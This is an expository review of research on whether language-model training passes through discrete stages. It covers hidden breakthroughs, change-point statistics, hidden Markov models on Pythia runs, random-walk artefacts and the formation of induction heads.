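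They also trained small networks on parity tasks. With 64 independent tasks, the transition in the total loss was 22.6 times as wide as that in the median task. The rank correlation between a task's frequency and its learning time was −0.80. In four repeats with new seeds or reassigned frequencies, it ranged from −0.63 to −0.77. Frequency therefore only roughly determines the order in which tasks are learned, even when the tasks are nominally equal in complexity.

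In another experiment, each of 32 tasks combined a private parity with one shared with seven other tasks. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and 1 otherwise. If a network has learned only one of the two parities, that parity determines the answer half the time and leaves both answers equally likely the other half, so the loss should average half a bit. On the task that Minniti and colleagues highlight, the network had learned the private parity by step 750, its loss stayed near half a bit for thousands of steps, and it first solved the task completely at step 11,400. This is a single run, but the loss at the plateau could be derived from the task, as in Parley's grammar.

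If a network lacks only one skill that many tasks share, the loss on all of those tasks should fall when it learns that skill. The quantization and Domino models have no such mechanism. This is probably the most plausible way for learning individual skills to produce something like a whole-network stage, although a very large part of the model's behaviour would have to depend on the missing skill.

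The order of learning also depends on the data. When examples of a composite skill were 1.1 times as common as examples of its component, the network learned the composite first in none of 96 cases. When they were five times as common, it did so in 73 of 96. An order of stages found with one data mixture may therefore not hold for another.

Minniti and colleagues then studied a three-layer transformer as it learned a slightly more natural task, turning digits into English number names. They recovered 13 candidate skills from its checkpoints. Three gained nearly all their effect in the first saved interval, and the others did so in separate periods between about steps 250 and 1,500. But the method requires each prediction either to use a skill or not, and it doesn't allow negative effects. Under these restrictions, the 13 skills accounted for 45% to 53% of the measured learning signal in each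 layer, compared with 75% to 79% for 13 unrestricted components. The all-or-nothing description therefore misses much of the learning signal, even on a task with simple rules. Minniti and colleagues have not yet tried the method on ordinary text or on large language models.

### Hidden breakthroughs

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden changes where the loss curve is smooth, without choosing beforehand which skills to examine. Their method, POLCA (Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation), divides each change in the loss by example and by direction in weight space.

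Between two checkpoints the weights move a little. The resulting change in an example's loss is approximately the gradient along each direction times the movement along it, added up over a set of perpendicular directions. Say an example has a gradient of −2 along one direction and 1.5 along another, and the weights move by 0.1 along both. The contributions are −0.20 and +0.15, so the loss changes by only −0.05. The ordinary loss curve looks almost flat, although the model has changed in two ways that matter for this example. (POLCA also corrects for curvature, but in practice the correction is small.)

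Kangaslahti and colleagues choose the directions in which the loss has the greatest curvature, measured at regular intervals during training. They add up each example's contributions along one direction to get a curve over time, then use a clustering algorithm to group examples with similar curves. They cluster separately for each direction, so one example can belong to several groups.

They applied POLCA to two three-layer transformers. The first, with 9 million parameters, learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering its ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions of the answer, but not the cases that involve carrying a 1. Carries made up at most 51% of any cluster, compared with 97% of the best POLCA cluster. The second model, with 40 million parameters, learned from English Wikipedia. Its POLCA clusters had grammatical themes, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the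 first clause of a sentence. One cluster held noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and another held similar-looking phrases such as list items. Along the direction that separated these two clusters, the loss on one tended to fall when the loss on the other rose.

Clustering algorithms can find groups in noise, so it matters how Kangaslahti and colleagues identify breakthroughs. They treat the point of greatest acceleration in each curve as its breakthrough. They call a cluster's breakthrough hidden if this point comes, on average, after the total loss has levelled off, which happens at step 1,000 of 10,000 in the arithmetic model. By this definition every curve has a breakthrough, and a curve of pure noise would usually have a hidden one.

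Several filters reduce the risk. The team drops directions along which the average loss rises over training, since these mostly reflect back-and-forth movement. Along each remaining direction, it drops the examples whose loss rises, an average of 2,361 out of 5,000 in the arithmetic model. The clustering algorithm also discards outliers and groups of fewer than 150 tokens. However, because the team keeps only curves that end lower, the remaining curves are guaranteed to trend downward, so the trend alone means little.

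The comparisons with other ways of dividing the loss are more informative:

| Curves used for clustering (arithmetic model) | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| POLCA, directions from checkpoints in shuffled order | 86% | 30.4% |
| POLCA, standard directions | 97% | 35.5% |

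The 3.1% for random directions shows that the definition doesn't flag everything in practice, and that the late changes are concentrated in certain directions. But the carry clusters appear even with random directions. They are the most convincing result, because the algorithm had no information about which sums involve carrying, and a chance group of 150 or more tokens would practically never be 97% carries.

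This is good evidence that examples which need the same skill change together, but weaker evidence that they change abruptly. To show abrupt change, someone would have to run the whole procedure on smooth curves with the same amount of noise, and on further training runs with new seeds. Kangaslahti and colleagues report neither. The learning-rate schedule is not a concern, because the rate stayed constant after the first 100 steps.

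It is unknown how the method would work on models with more than a billion parameters. Computing the directions of sharpest curvature takes a lot of computation, although other directions that take less to find might work nearly as well. The wide spacing of public checkpoints is a harder problem. The team measured the Wikipedia model every 200 steps, and they acknowledge that with wider gaps the curves contain less information for clustering.

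### Why a smooth loss decides nothing

All three theories explain how a smooth loss could conceal separate steps. But learning that is gradual all the way down also produces a smooth loss, and it can even produce the same formula. Take the quantization model again, and let t_k be the time at which skill k arrives. Now replace each step with a gradual decline, so that the excess loss on tokens that need skill k falls as e^(−t/t_k) from the first update. There is no plateau and no jump. Going from 10% to 90% learned takes a 22-fold increase in training time. Yet the total,

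p_1 × e^(−t/t_1) + p_2 × e^(−t/t_2) + …

is again proportional to t^(−a/(1+a)) once t is large. With a = 0.5, the gradual curve lies about 11% below the stepped one and runs parallel to it on a log-log plot, and rescaling time removes even that difference. The power law comes from the frequencies of the skills, so finding one in the loss says nothing about whether the skills arrive in steps. Minniti and colleagues likewise warn that a scaling curve alone can't establish their mechanism.

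A smooth loss curve also does not count against whole-network stages, because what a model learns could change at a boundary between stages while the loss keeps falling at the same rate.

Researchers could distinguish gradual learning from hidden steps by using closely spaced checkpoints to measure the width of each skill's transition, meaning how much training it takes. If learning is stepwise, the transitions should get narrower as researchers divide the test examples more finely, until each group depends on one skill, whereas if learning is gradual, they should stay wide however fine the division. Sets of examples that isolate one known operation, such as carrying in arithmetic, are better for this test than single tokens, since most tokens may depend on several skills.

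Michaud and colleagues sensibly suggest using several seeds to check whether apparent jumps are real, but averaging the runs first can hide the jumps. If a skill jumps at step 8,000 in one run and at step 12,000 in another, an average over many such runs will rise gradually even though the skill jumped in every run. Researchers should measure the width of the jump within each run before comparing runs.

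Narrow transitions would form whole-network stages only if they bunched in time. The quantization model predicts no bunching, with the number of skills learned by time t growing smoothly as t^(1/(1+a)). Evidence against the model would be many skills of quite different frequencies changing at about the same time, with quieter periods between the bunches. Determining how far apart two bunches must be to be distinguished from one is a separate statistical problem.

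## When overlapping transitions can be told apart statistically

Any measured series from a training run can be written as a sum of S-shaped steps plus noise. With x for the logarithm of the number of tokens,

y(x) = h₁ × S((x − τ₁)/w₁) + h₂ × S((x − τ₂)/w₂) + … + noise

Here S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1. Each step has a height h, a midpoint τ and a scale w. It goes from 10% to 90% complete over a stretch of 2 × log 9, or about 4.39, times w, and that stretch is its transition width. Logarithms here are natural, so a doubling of tokens is a distance of 0.69. The formula fits both pictures of a large model, which disagree only about how many steps there are and whether they bunch. (The series should be a continuous measure such as the loss, because a pass-or-fail score can turn a wide step into a narrow one.)

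### Two steps or one wide one

Suppose two steps have the same height and scale, and their midpoints lie a distance d apart. If d is large, the rate of change of y has two peaks with a dip between them. If d is small, the peaks merge. Halfway between the steps there is a dip only if both individual rate curves bend upwards at that point. The rate curve of a logistic step starts to bend upwards again once the step is 79% complete, which happens 1.317w after its midpoint. Two peaks therefore need

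d > 2 × 1.317w ≈ 2.63w

or about 0.6 of the 10–90% width. Just above the limit, the dip is too shallow to find in real data. At 1.2 times the limit it is about 4% deep, at 1.5 times about 20%, and at twice the limit about half.

The skills of the quantization model show what this means for a training run. In the earlier example, skill k arrives at a time proportional to k^1.5, so the distances between neighbours in log time are 1.04, 0.61, 0.43, 0.33, 0.27 and so on. If each skill takes a doubling of tokens to go from 10% to 90%, the limit is 0.42, and only the first four skills are far enough from their neighbours. This is an illustration, since nobody has measured these widths for the skills of a large model, and it assumes steps of equal height. The result depends heavily on the width:

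| Growth in tokens from 10% to 90% learned | Smallest gap that gives two peaks | Skills that separate from their neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1-fold | 0.06 | First 26 |
| 1.5-fold | 0.24 | First 6 |
| 2-fold | 0.42 | First 4 |
| 4-fold | 0.83 | First 2 |
| 10-fold | 1.38 | None |

Even these counts are too high, because they treat each pair of neighbouring skills in isolation. Adding up the whole series with equal heights and two-fold widths leaves separate peaks only for skills 1 and 2, after which the rate of change rises continuously as later skills overlap. If the heights instead fall as k^−1.5, like the shares of tokens in the quantization model, skill 3 also keeps a shallow peak, and the rate declines smoothly after it.

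Fitting curves instead of looking for peaks can in principle separate two steps at any distance, if the exact shape of a step is known and the noise is low enough. But two steps at the limit look almost the same as one step that is a third wider. The two curves never differ by more than about 1.4% of the total rise, so the noise would have to be well below that, and nobody knows the true shape of a learning curve that precisely.

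### How large a change has to be

Noise sets a second limit. The usual statistical tool is change-point detection. Say the noise has standard deviation σ and the level of the series jumps by Δ. Averaging m checkpoints after the jump reduces the noise to σ/√m, so the jump stands out from the noise by a factor of Δ√m/σ. The analyst doesn't know where the jump is, though, and has to try all n checkpoints. The largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution is typically about √(2 log n), so a detectable jump needs roughly

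(Δ/σ) × √m > √(2 log n)

For a run with 154 checkpoints, the right-hand side is 3.2. To detect a jump of one noise unit, the segment then needs about 10 checkpoints, or about 20 on each side if both levels have to be estimated from equally short segments. This is a rule of thumb, because tests at neighbouring checkpoints overlap and so are not independent.

*Optimal change point detection in Gaussian processes* (2015) proves that every test for a single shift in the mean of a series has an error rate above a chosen level if the shift is smaller than a certain constant times √(f(0)/m), where m is the length of the shortest segment that the test allows. Two standard tests come within a logarithmic factor of this bound. The quantity f(0) measures the slow fluctuations in the noise, and it grows when successive errors tend to have the same sign. That probably matters here, because neighbouring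 checkpoints share nearly all of their training. If the correlation between neighbours' errors is 0.5 and decays geometrically, f(0) is three times what it would be for independent errors, so 30 checkpoints are needed instead of 10.

The minimum segment length an analyst allows also affects how easily false boundaries appear. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) gives an example with 1,000 observations and a test for a simultaneous change in mean and variance. Two neighboring observations can have nearly equal values by chance, so a segment containing only those two can have an estimated variance near zero, which makes the evidence for a change look very strong. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, the test needs a threshold of 17.3 if segments can be as short as two observations, but only 13.5 if they must contain at least ten.

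All of this assumes that the level is flat between jumps, which is rarely true of a model in training. If a measure rises in a straight line by a total of two noise units over 154 checkpoints, the second half averages one unit more than the first, with a standard error of 0.16 units. A test for a jump in the middle would find a change of 6.2 standard errors, although the series contains no jump. With a trend like this, a significant change point is evidence only that the series isn't flat.

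### What checkpoint spacing allows

Pythia has 11 checkpoints up to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. A doubling of training that starts at step 1,000 therefore adds one checkpoint, and one that starts at step 10,000 adds ten. By the rule of thumb, a stage that lasts one doubling and differs from its neighbours by one noise unit is detectable only after about step 10,000, or 20 billion tokens. Before that, the change has to exceed about three noise units.

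Many early changes are far larger than that, so they are easier to detect than to time. Suppose a score is low at step 512, intermediate at step 1,000 and high at step 2,000. The transition could have taken a few dozen steps around step 1,000, or most of the period from step 512 to step 2,000. There could also have been two transitions, one before step 1,000 and one after. Induction heads form in roughly this part of training, so measurements this widely spaced make it hard to tell how abruptly they form.

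The spacing also affects methods that treat the checkpoints as an evenly spaced series. Of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, 134 lie at step 10,000 or later, but they cover only 22% of a log axis that starts at step 1. A method that weights every checkpoint equally will place most of its boundaries in this part of the run, unless the early changes are very large.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model represents a series as jumps between a fixed number of unobserved states. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied such models to training, summarising each checkpoint with 14 statistics of the weights, including their average size, their variance and the typical singular values of the weight matrices. Each hidden state has its own mean and covariance for these statistics, and each move between states has a probability. A standard algorithm fits these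 values to the observed runs and assigns a state to every checkpoint. Hu and colleagues call the resulting diagram of states and moves a training map.

The analyst has to choose the number of states. Adding states never makes the fit worse, so Hu and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty of log n for each extra parameter. They compute it on a fifth of the runs, held out from fitting.

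This sounds like a way to discover how many stages there are, but it is not. A fit with five states returns five states whatever the data look like, and BIC only compares different numbers of states with each other. A smooth trend isn't among the options. The straight line from before shows what happens. Cutting a line that rises by R into K flat pieces leaves a squared error of nR²/(12K²). With a penalty of log n for each piece's level and another for its boundary, a simplified version of the criterion picks the K that minimises

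nR²/(12K²σ²) + 2K log n

For a line that has no stages and rises by 7 noise units over 154 checkpoints, the best-fitting number of stages, K, is 5. If the line rises by 20 noise units, the best K is 10. K therefore depends on the measurement precision and the number of checkpoints. Holding out some of the runs doesn't help, because they follow the same line.

Hu and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, 40 times on the CIFAR-100 dataset and describe its learning as smooth and insensitive to the random seed. The hidden Markov model still divided training into a chain of states, which all 40 runs passed through in the same order. Two measures of the size of the weights rose at every transition, and the transitions looked much alike, so the model seems to have cut a steady drift into pieces.

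The method does better on grokking. Hu and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113 with 40 seeds. The runs took different routes through the map, and those that went through certain optional states took longer to generalise. In a more stable version of the same experiment, all runs followed one route, with memorisation in one state and generalisation in another. The validation loss here is independent evidence of an abrupt change. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes discrete states, and they mention a related model, the autoregressive hidden Markov model, that allows both jumps and continuous change. Comparing their model with one of that kind would be much more informative about stages than comparing five states with six.

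### Fifty runs of Pythia

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest set of repeated runs for this question. It trains Pythia models of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on nine new seeds each, which makes ten runs per size and about 7,000 new checkpoints. The seeds vary the starting weights and the composition of the batches. Everything else is the same, including the learning-rate schedule, so stage boundaries that recur in all the runs could still come from the shared training setup.

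They fitted hidden Markov models to similar weight statistics and used five states, which was close to the best number by BIC at every size. (Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tried 1 to 20 states on 14M models with differently ordered data and also arrived at five, but with the same 14 statistics as Hu and colleagues, so this is hardly independent support.) The moves between states came at these steps on average:

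| Model size | First move | Second move | Third move | Fourth move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14M | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31M | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160M | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410M (without two unstable runs) | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

In the paper's text, the second and third moves fall between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which doesn't match these averages. For the four smaller sizes, the runs differ by at most about 3,500 steps. For the 410M model, the timing of the first three moves varies by more than 20,000 steps, even without the unstable runs.

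The close agreement between seeds doesn't show that the boundaries are real, because if ten runs follow the same smooth curve, any fixed rule will divide it at about the same place in each. After the first transition, the four remaining states of the 14M model last 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps, which is how a slow drift divided into equal pieces would look. The other sizes are less regular, so drift can't be the whole explanation, but a smooth alternative would be the obvious thing to test first.

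The first transition has more support from other measures. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal activations. The classifiers started to improve around step 1,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions also rose mainly after step 1,000. The team uses these measures to identify an initial learning phase between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and a "critical" phase between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

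The accuracy tests locate the boundary at step 10,000 only roughly. To save computation, the team ran them at steps 1,000, 3,000, 13,000 and every 10,000 steps after that, so the boundary could be anywhere between 3,000 and 13,000. Answers from different seeds agreed most around step 1,000, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and kappa fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000. The team suspects that some of the early agreement arose because all the models at first chose the same wrong default answers.

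The hidden Markov models were most useful for finding runs that went wrong. Two of the ten 410M runs had loss spikes and ended with poor scores. Both left the usual chain of states long before their scores dropped, and both later returned to earlier states, which none of the other 48 runs did. But nobody could have used this as an early warning, because the team needed about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

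### Random walks that look like development

Researchers often summarise thousands of weights or activations by their principal components, the few directions along which the checkpoints vary most. Plotted this way, a training run tends to trace a smooth curve with a few turns. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that a random walk traces the same kind of curve, so the turns alone are not evidence of boundaries between stages.

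In a space with many more dimensions than steps, random steps are almost perpendicular to each other. The squared distance between two points of the walk then depends only on the number of steps between them, so the order in time is the only structure left for the principal components to find. Over a walk of n steps, the position along component k is proportional to

cos(πkt/n)

and the component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component takes 61% and the second 15%, although no direction is special in any way. The first component moves steadily from one extreme to the other. The second goes down and comes back, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola that turns halfway through the run. The third component turns after one third and two thirds of the run. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these formulas almost perfectly, and they hold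 for almost any distribution of the random steps.

Under the formulas, the turns fall at fixed fractions of whatever window the analyst chose, so changing the window is a simple way to check for this artefact. If someone leaves out the last half of the checkpoints and repeats the analysis, a turn at step 70,000 caused by the artefact will move to about step 35,000, while a real change would stay where it was.

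Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared their formulas for random walks with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. The higher components closely resembled those of a random walk, but the first component accounted for much more of the variance than it would in one, particularly late in training. They conclude that the network behaves like a random walk with a strong drift in one direction, so the fair comparison for a training run is a walk with drift.

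They also describe a random walk that has "two distinct phases" even though its rules never change. At every step, the walk moves at random and is pulled back towards a minimum by a fixed fraction α of its distance from that minimum. If it starts at the minimum, it first spreads out like a free random walk, until the pull balances the random steps. From then on it stays at a nearly constant distance. With α = 0.01, this takes about 50 steps. Anyone who plotted the distance from the starting point would see growth followed by a plateau, and might well call them stages. Measuring the width of the transition would show that it is very gradual, because the squared distance takes about 22 times as long to reach 90% of its final value as it takes to reach 10%.

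### Null models

The remedy for these artefacts is to run the whole analysis on artificial data that contain no stages. Such data come from a null model, which copies the ordinary features of a run but leaves out the one in question. Different claims need different null models:

| Null model | How to build it | What it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth curve | Fit a curve without steps and add noise with the same size and correlation | Boundaries that come from a trend or a gentle bend |
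| One wide step | Replace two neighbouring steps by a single wider one | Splitting one transition into two |
| Random walk with drift | Keep the distance moved between checkpoints and the overall drift, but randomise the other directions | Turns and plateaus in principal components |
| Shifted measures | Slide each measure's curve along the time axis by a random amount | Boundaries of different measures that coincide by chance |

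The artificial runs should have the same checkpoints as the real one and go through the same smoothing and choice of settings. If a method finds four boundaries in the real run, and at least four in 300 of 1,000 artificial runs, then the four boundaries are no evidence of stages. This test takes very little compute compared with training a model, but surprisingly, neither van der Wal and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues compare their states with a smooth alternative. Hoogland and colleagues cite the random-walk result as a reason for caution about projecting the loss landscape into a few dimensions, but their boundaries also depend on smoothing and a threshold, and would benefit from the same test.

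### When more measures help

Several measures together can separate transitions that no single one can. Suppose two steps, S₁ and S₂, lie closer together than the limit. One measure gets 80% of its rise from the first step and 20% from the second, and another measure has the opposite mix:

A = 0.8 S₁ + 0.2 S₂
B = 0.2 S₁ + 0.8 S₂

Neither curve shows two peaks, but (4A − B)/3 equals S₁ exactly and (4B − A)/3 equals S₂, so S₁ and S₂ can be recovered however close together they are. If the errors in A and B are independent, the recovered curves are about 1.4 times as noisy as A or B. With a 60/40 mix instead of 80/20, they are 3.6 times as noisy, and with a 50/50 mix, S₁ and S₂ can't be separated.

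This only works if we know in what proportions each benchmark draws on the different skills. We can't work that out from the curves alone, because many other mixtures would fit equally well. The proportions have to come from the design of the test or from interventions on the model. For example, sums that involve carrying should depend on the carrying skill much more than sums that don't. A hundred benchmarks that draw on the same skills in the same proportions would provide almost no more information than one.

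More measures also average out noise, but correlated errors limit the gain. If the errors of 144 measures have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their average is only as precise as that of about 3 independent measures. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) followed all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of Pythia-1B through its 154 checkpoints on a bracket-matching task. The sensitivity of the model's predictions to a component's weights tended to change along with their dependence on that component. The median partial rank correlation was 0.51, but this was largely a trend that the whole model shared, so the components don't provide 144 independent confirmations. The shared trend might be a sign of whole-network stages, or it might just be slow drift or an effect of the learning rate.

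Coincidences are also more common than they seem. Suppose three unrelated measures each have four boundaries, scattered at random on a log axis between steps 1,000 and 143,000. If boundaries within a factor of 1.2 of each other count as matching, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one boundary of the first measure has a match in both of the others.

### Tests for a claimed boundary

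Someone who claims to have found a boundary between stages should be able to show the following:

- A description with the boundary predicts runs that played no part in the fitting better than a smooth curve does, with realistic correlation in the noise.
- The transition covers several checkpoints. If it doesn't, the claim should give only the interval in which the change happened and say nothing about how abrupt it was.
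- The boundary stays in place if the analyst drops every other checkpoint, cuts off the end of the run, or adds a state to the model.
- It recurs with other seeds, and the transition is narrow within each run and not just at a similar time on average.
- It appears in measures that respond to different skills or different parts of the network, more often than it would with randomly shifted curves.
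- It doesn't simply follow a scheduled change, which takes a run with a different schedule to establish, since more seeds with the same schedule can't.

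## The induction-head transition in models above a billion parameters

The point when large models form induction heads is the most likely stage boundary for them to share, if they share any. It comes early in training and shows up in several measures at once, and researchers have looked for it in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

### How the circuit copies from context

Take the sequence "plum seven lamp cord plum", and assume that each word is one token. The words have nothing to do with each other, so the only clue to the next token is that "seven" followed "plum" last time. An induction circuit uses that clue in four steps:

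1. At "seven", a previous-token head in an early layer attends one position back and adds information about "plum" to the model's internal state for "seven".
2. At the second "plum", an induction head in a later layer compares the current token with the information that step 1 left at each earlier position.
3. The only match is at "seven", so the head puts most of its attention there.
4. The head copies the token at that position, which raises the probability of "seven" as the next token.

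Without step 1, the position of "seven" would hold no information about the token before it, so the induction head would have nothing to match. The circuit therefore needs heads in two different layers, so ordinary one-layer models don't form it. Unlike a table of word-pair frequencies, the circuit works for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

The term "induction head" and the claim that large models go through a transition both come from Anthropic. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as a head that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token it should copy and raises that token's probability. The prefix-matching score measures the average share of a head's attention that goes to that token, so a perfect head would score 1.

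The in-context learning score, which Hoogland and colleagues also tracked, is a measure of the whole model. It is the difference between the model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th. If the difference is 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

### The original evidence

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, with one training run per model. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, describes the study as limited to models of at most 100 million parameters, but that is wrong. The original table lists six "full-scale" models with 13 million, 42 million, 200 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Two of them are above a billion. It is true, though, that the most detailed evidence comes from much smaller models:

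| | Small models | Full-scale models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 1 to 6 layers | 4 to 40 layers, 13 million to 13 billion parameters |
| Snapshots per model | 200, evenly spaced | 15 (14 for the 13B model), each at about twice the step of the last |
| When the change occurred | 1 to 3 billion tokens | 2.5 to 5 billion tokens |
| Removal of single heads | Yes | No |

In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed in this window and the in-context learning gap grew abruptly, from below 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. The final gap was nearly the same for all model sizes, even though larger models predict better. They gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text.

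The total loss, which normally falls more and more slowly, also briefly fell faster again, leaving a visible bump in the loss curve. Olsson and colleagues found this nowhere else in training. Most transitions are too small to show in the total loss, so this one must affect a great many predictions.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" compares a model's predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book before and after the training window in which induction heads form. Most of the changes were on repeated text. The model became much better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", as a copying rule would, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

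They also plotted each model's losses on 10,000 individual tokens along the first two principal components, and the path of every model with more than one layer turned sharply in the same window. Such turns are weak evidence by themselves, since random walks also produce them. The comparison with the one-layer model is more useful, because it formed no induction heads and its path did not turn there.

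### Why the causal evidence is weaker for large models

Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time from the small models and measured the effect on in-context learning. In the models without feed-forward layers, induction heads accounted for nearly all in-context learning from the start of the transition to the end of training. Removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with feed-forward layers, but this result is harder to interpret because the attention and feed-forward layers interact.

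"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" did not test the full-scale models by removing every head in turn, because that would have taken too much computation. The computation needed grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so the test would take about 10,000 times as much for the 13B model as for the 13M one.

Another experiment changed the architecture to let each head blend the information it uses for matching at one position with that from the position before. This makes step 1 of the circuit unnecessary. If induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, one-layer models should now show the jump, and two-layer models should show it earlier. Both predictions held. This is better evidence than a coincidence in timing, because the heads and the ability shifted together when the architecture changed. But the experiment covered only one- and two-layer models.

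Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence that induction heads do most of the in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for large models. They also suggest that the model may be learning at this point how to make heads in different layers work together, and that induction heads are only one of several mechanisms this makes possible. Larger models have more heads available to form the other mechanisms.

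Which heads count as induction heads is also less clear in large models. The scores separate them from other heads less sharply than in small models. In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attend to the right token and then lower its probability. Some heads in the 13B model that pass the test on random tokens also match more abstract patterns. One handles lines such as "purple frog: 2", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. On a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type.

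### Predicting when the heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked what determines when induction heads emerge. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each, varying the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence). They added six Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

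For each model, they followed the best prefix-matching score of any head. They fitted three connected straight lines to its curve and took the point where the first line meets the second as the "emergence point". This marks the start of the rise, not its completion. Across 35 models, the fitted relation was

updates until emergence = e^13.26 × B^−0.37 × C^−0.62

Pythia has a batch size (B) of 1,024 and a context size (C) of 2,048, so the formula e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62) gives 574,000 / (13.0 × 113), or about 390 updates. At 2.1 million tokens per update, that is roughly 820 million tokens, or 0.3% of the run.

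With larger batches, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23%, but each update uses twice as many tokens, so the number of tokens rises by 55%. Two models can therefore form induction heads at quite different token counts just because their developers chose different batch sizes.

When Aoyama and colleagues included model size in their regression, it had no significant effect on when induction heads emerged (p = 0.966), so size matters little for the timing, if at all. Within the 95% confidence interval, a tenfold increase in size could bring emergence forward by up to about a quarter or delay it by up to about a third. Over the whole range from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the shift could be nearly twofold either way. (They call this range more than three orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 140.)

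This conclusion is less secure above a billion parameters. Only three of the 35 models are that large, and none of them was part of the experiments that varied batch and context size. All the Pythia models have the same settings. The predicted emergence point falls between their checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, so differences between model sizes within that interval would be hard to see.

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed emergence points in tokens, but this overstates the formula's accuracy. The number of tokens is the number of updates times B times C, so the predicted and observed values both include B and C, which are known quantities that vary enormously between models. For models left out of the fitting, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in updates, which is a fairer measure and still a good result.

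The models of Olsson and colleagues provide a rough test of the formula on new data. Their context size was 8,192, and each update covered about a million tokens, or 128 sequences. For these values, the formula predicts that induction heads emerge after about 360 updates, or 0.4 billion tokens. The small models began to change at about 1 billion tokens and the full-scale ones at about 2.5 billion, so the prediction is too early by a factor of roughly three to seven.

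Part of the gap may come from differing definitions, since Olsson and colleagues marked the window by the in-context learning score. The context was also four times longer than any used in the fit, and Aoyama and colleagues note that a long context can make it harder to find the right earlier token. The formula also has no term for the learning rate, and in the small models warmup lasted until 1.5 billion tokens, well into the transition. The formula seems safest to use only for training recipes like those used to fit it.

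### What makes the rise steep

Batch size mainly affected when the heads formed, but repetition in the training text made them strengthen faster. When Aoyama and colleagues increased the share of training sequences that contained a repeated pair of tokens, keeping batch and context size the same, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply and reached a higher level. The increase had no significant effect on when the rise began. Longer contexts also made the rise steeper, probably because they contain more repeated pairs. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

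They then generated artificial text in which they controlled how often a token repeated one from earlier in the same context, and how often the token after it was also the same as last time. When 10% of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the next token matched at least 30% of the time, but not if it matched 10% or 20% of the time. The rate of matches mattered more than twice as much as the rate of repeats.

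The width of the induction-head transition can vary between transformers. A model trained on code, where names and phrases often repeat, might have a much sharper transition than a model of the same size trained on more varied text.

When the stage appears to begin also depends on the measure used. In the sample run that Aoyama and colleagues show, attention to the right token rose slightly before the model's accuracy at predicting it. Their separate fits for the two measures imply that accuracy starts to rise about 10% later than attention does under Pythia's settings, but about three times as late with a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024.

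### Pythia and OLMo

Xu tracked individual heads in Pythia 1B by comparing how much attention each gives to the correct token with how much it gives to others. The head that ends up strongest had a ratio of 3.9 at 1.1 billion training tokens and 172 at 6.3 billion. At least one head had already reached 125 by 2.1 billion. These figures are consistent with the transition starting at around 0.8 billion tokens, with some heads strengthening quickly and others later.

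OLMo models are much less informative here. Aoyama and colleagues left them out of their analysis, since the first checkpoint comes at about 4 billion tokens and the heads have probably formed by then. (OLMo 1B, which Xu studied, has one at 2 billion.)

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) looked at other specialised heads, including some in the circuit that solves indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Name mover heads, which copy the right name, appeared at similar token counts in models of different sizes. So did successor heads, which continue sequences such as the days of the week, and copy suppression heads, which reduce the probability of a token the model would otherwise repeat.

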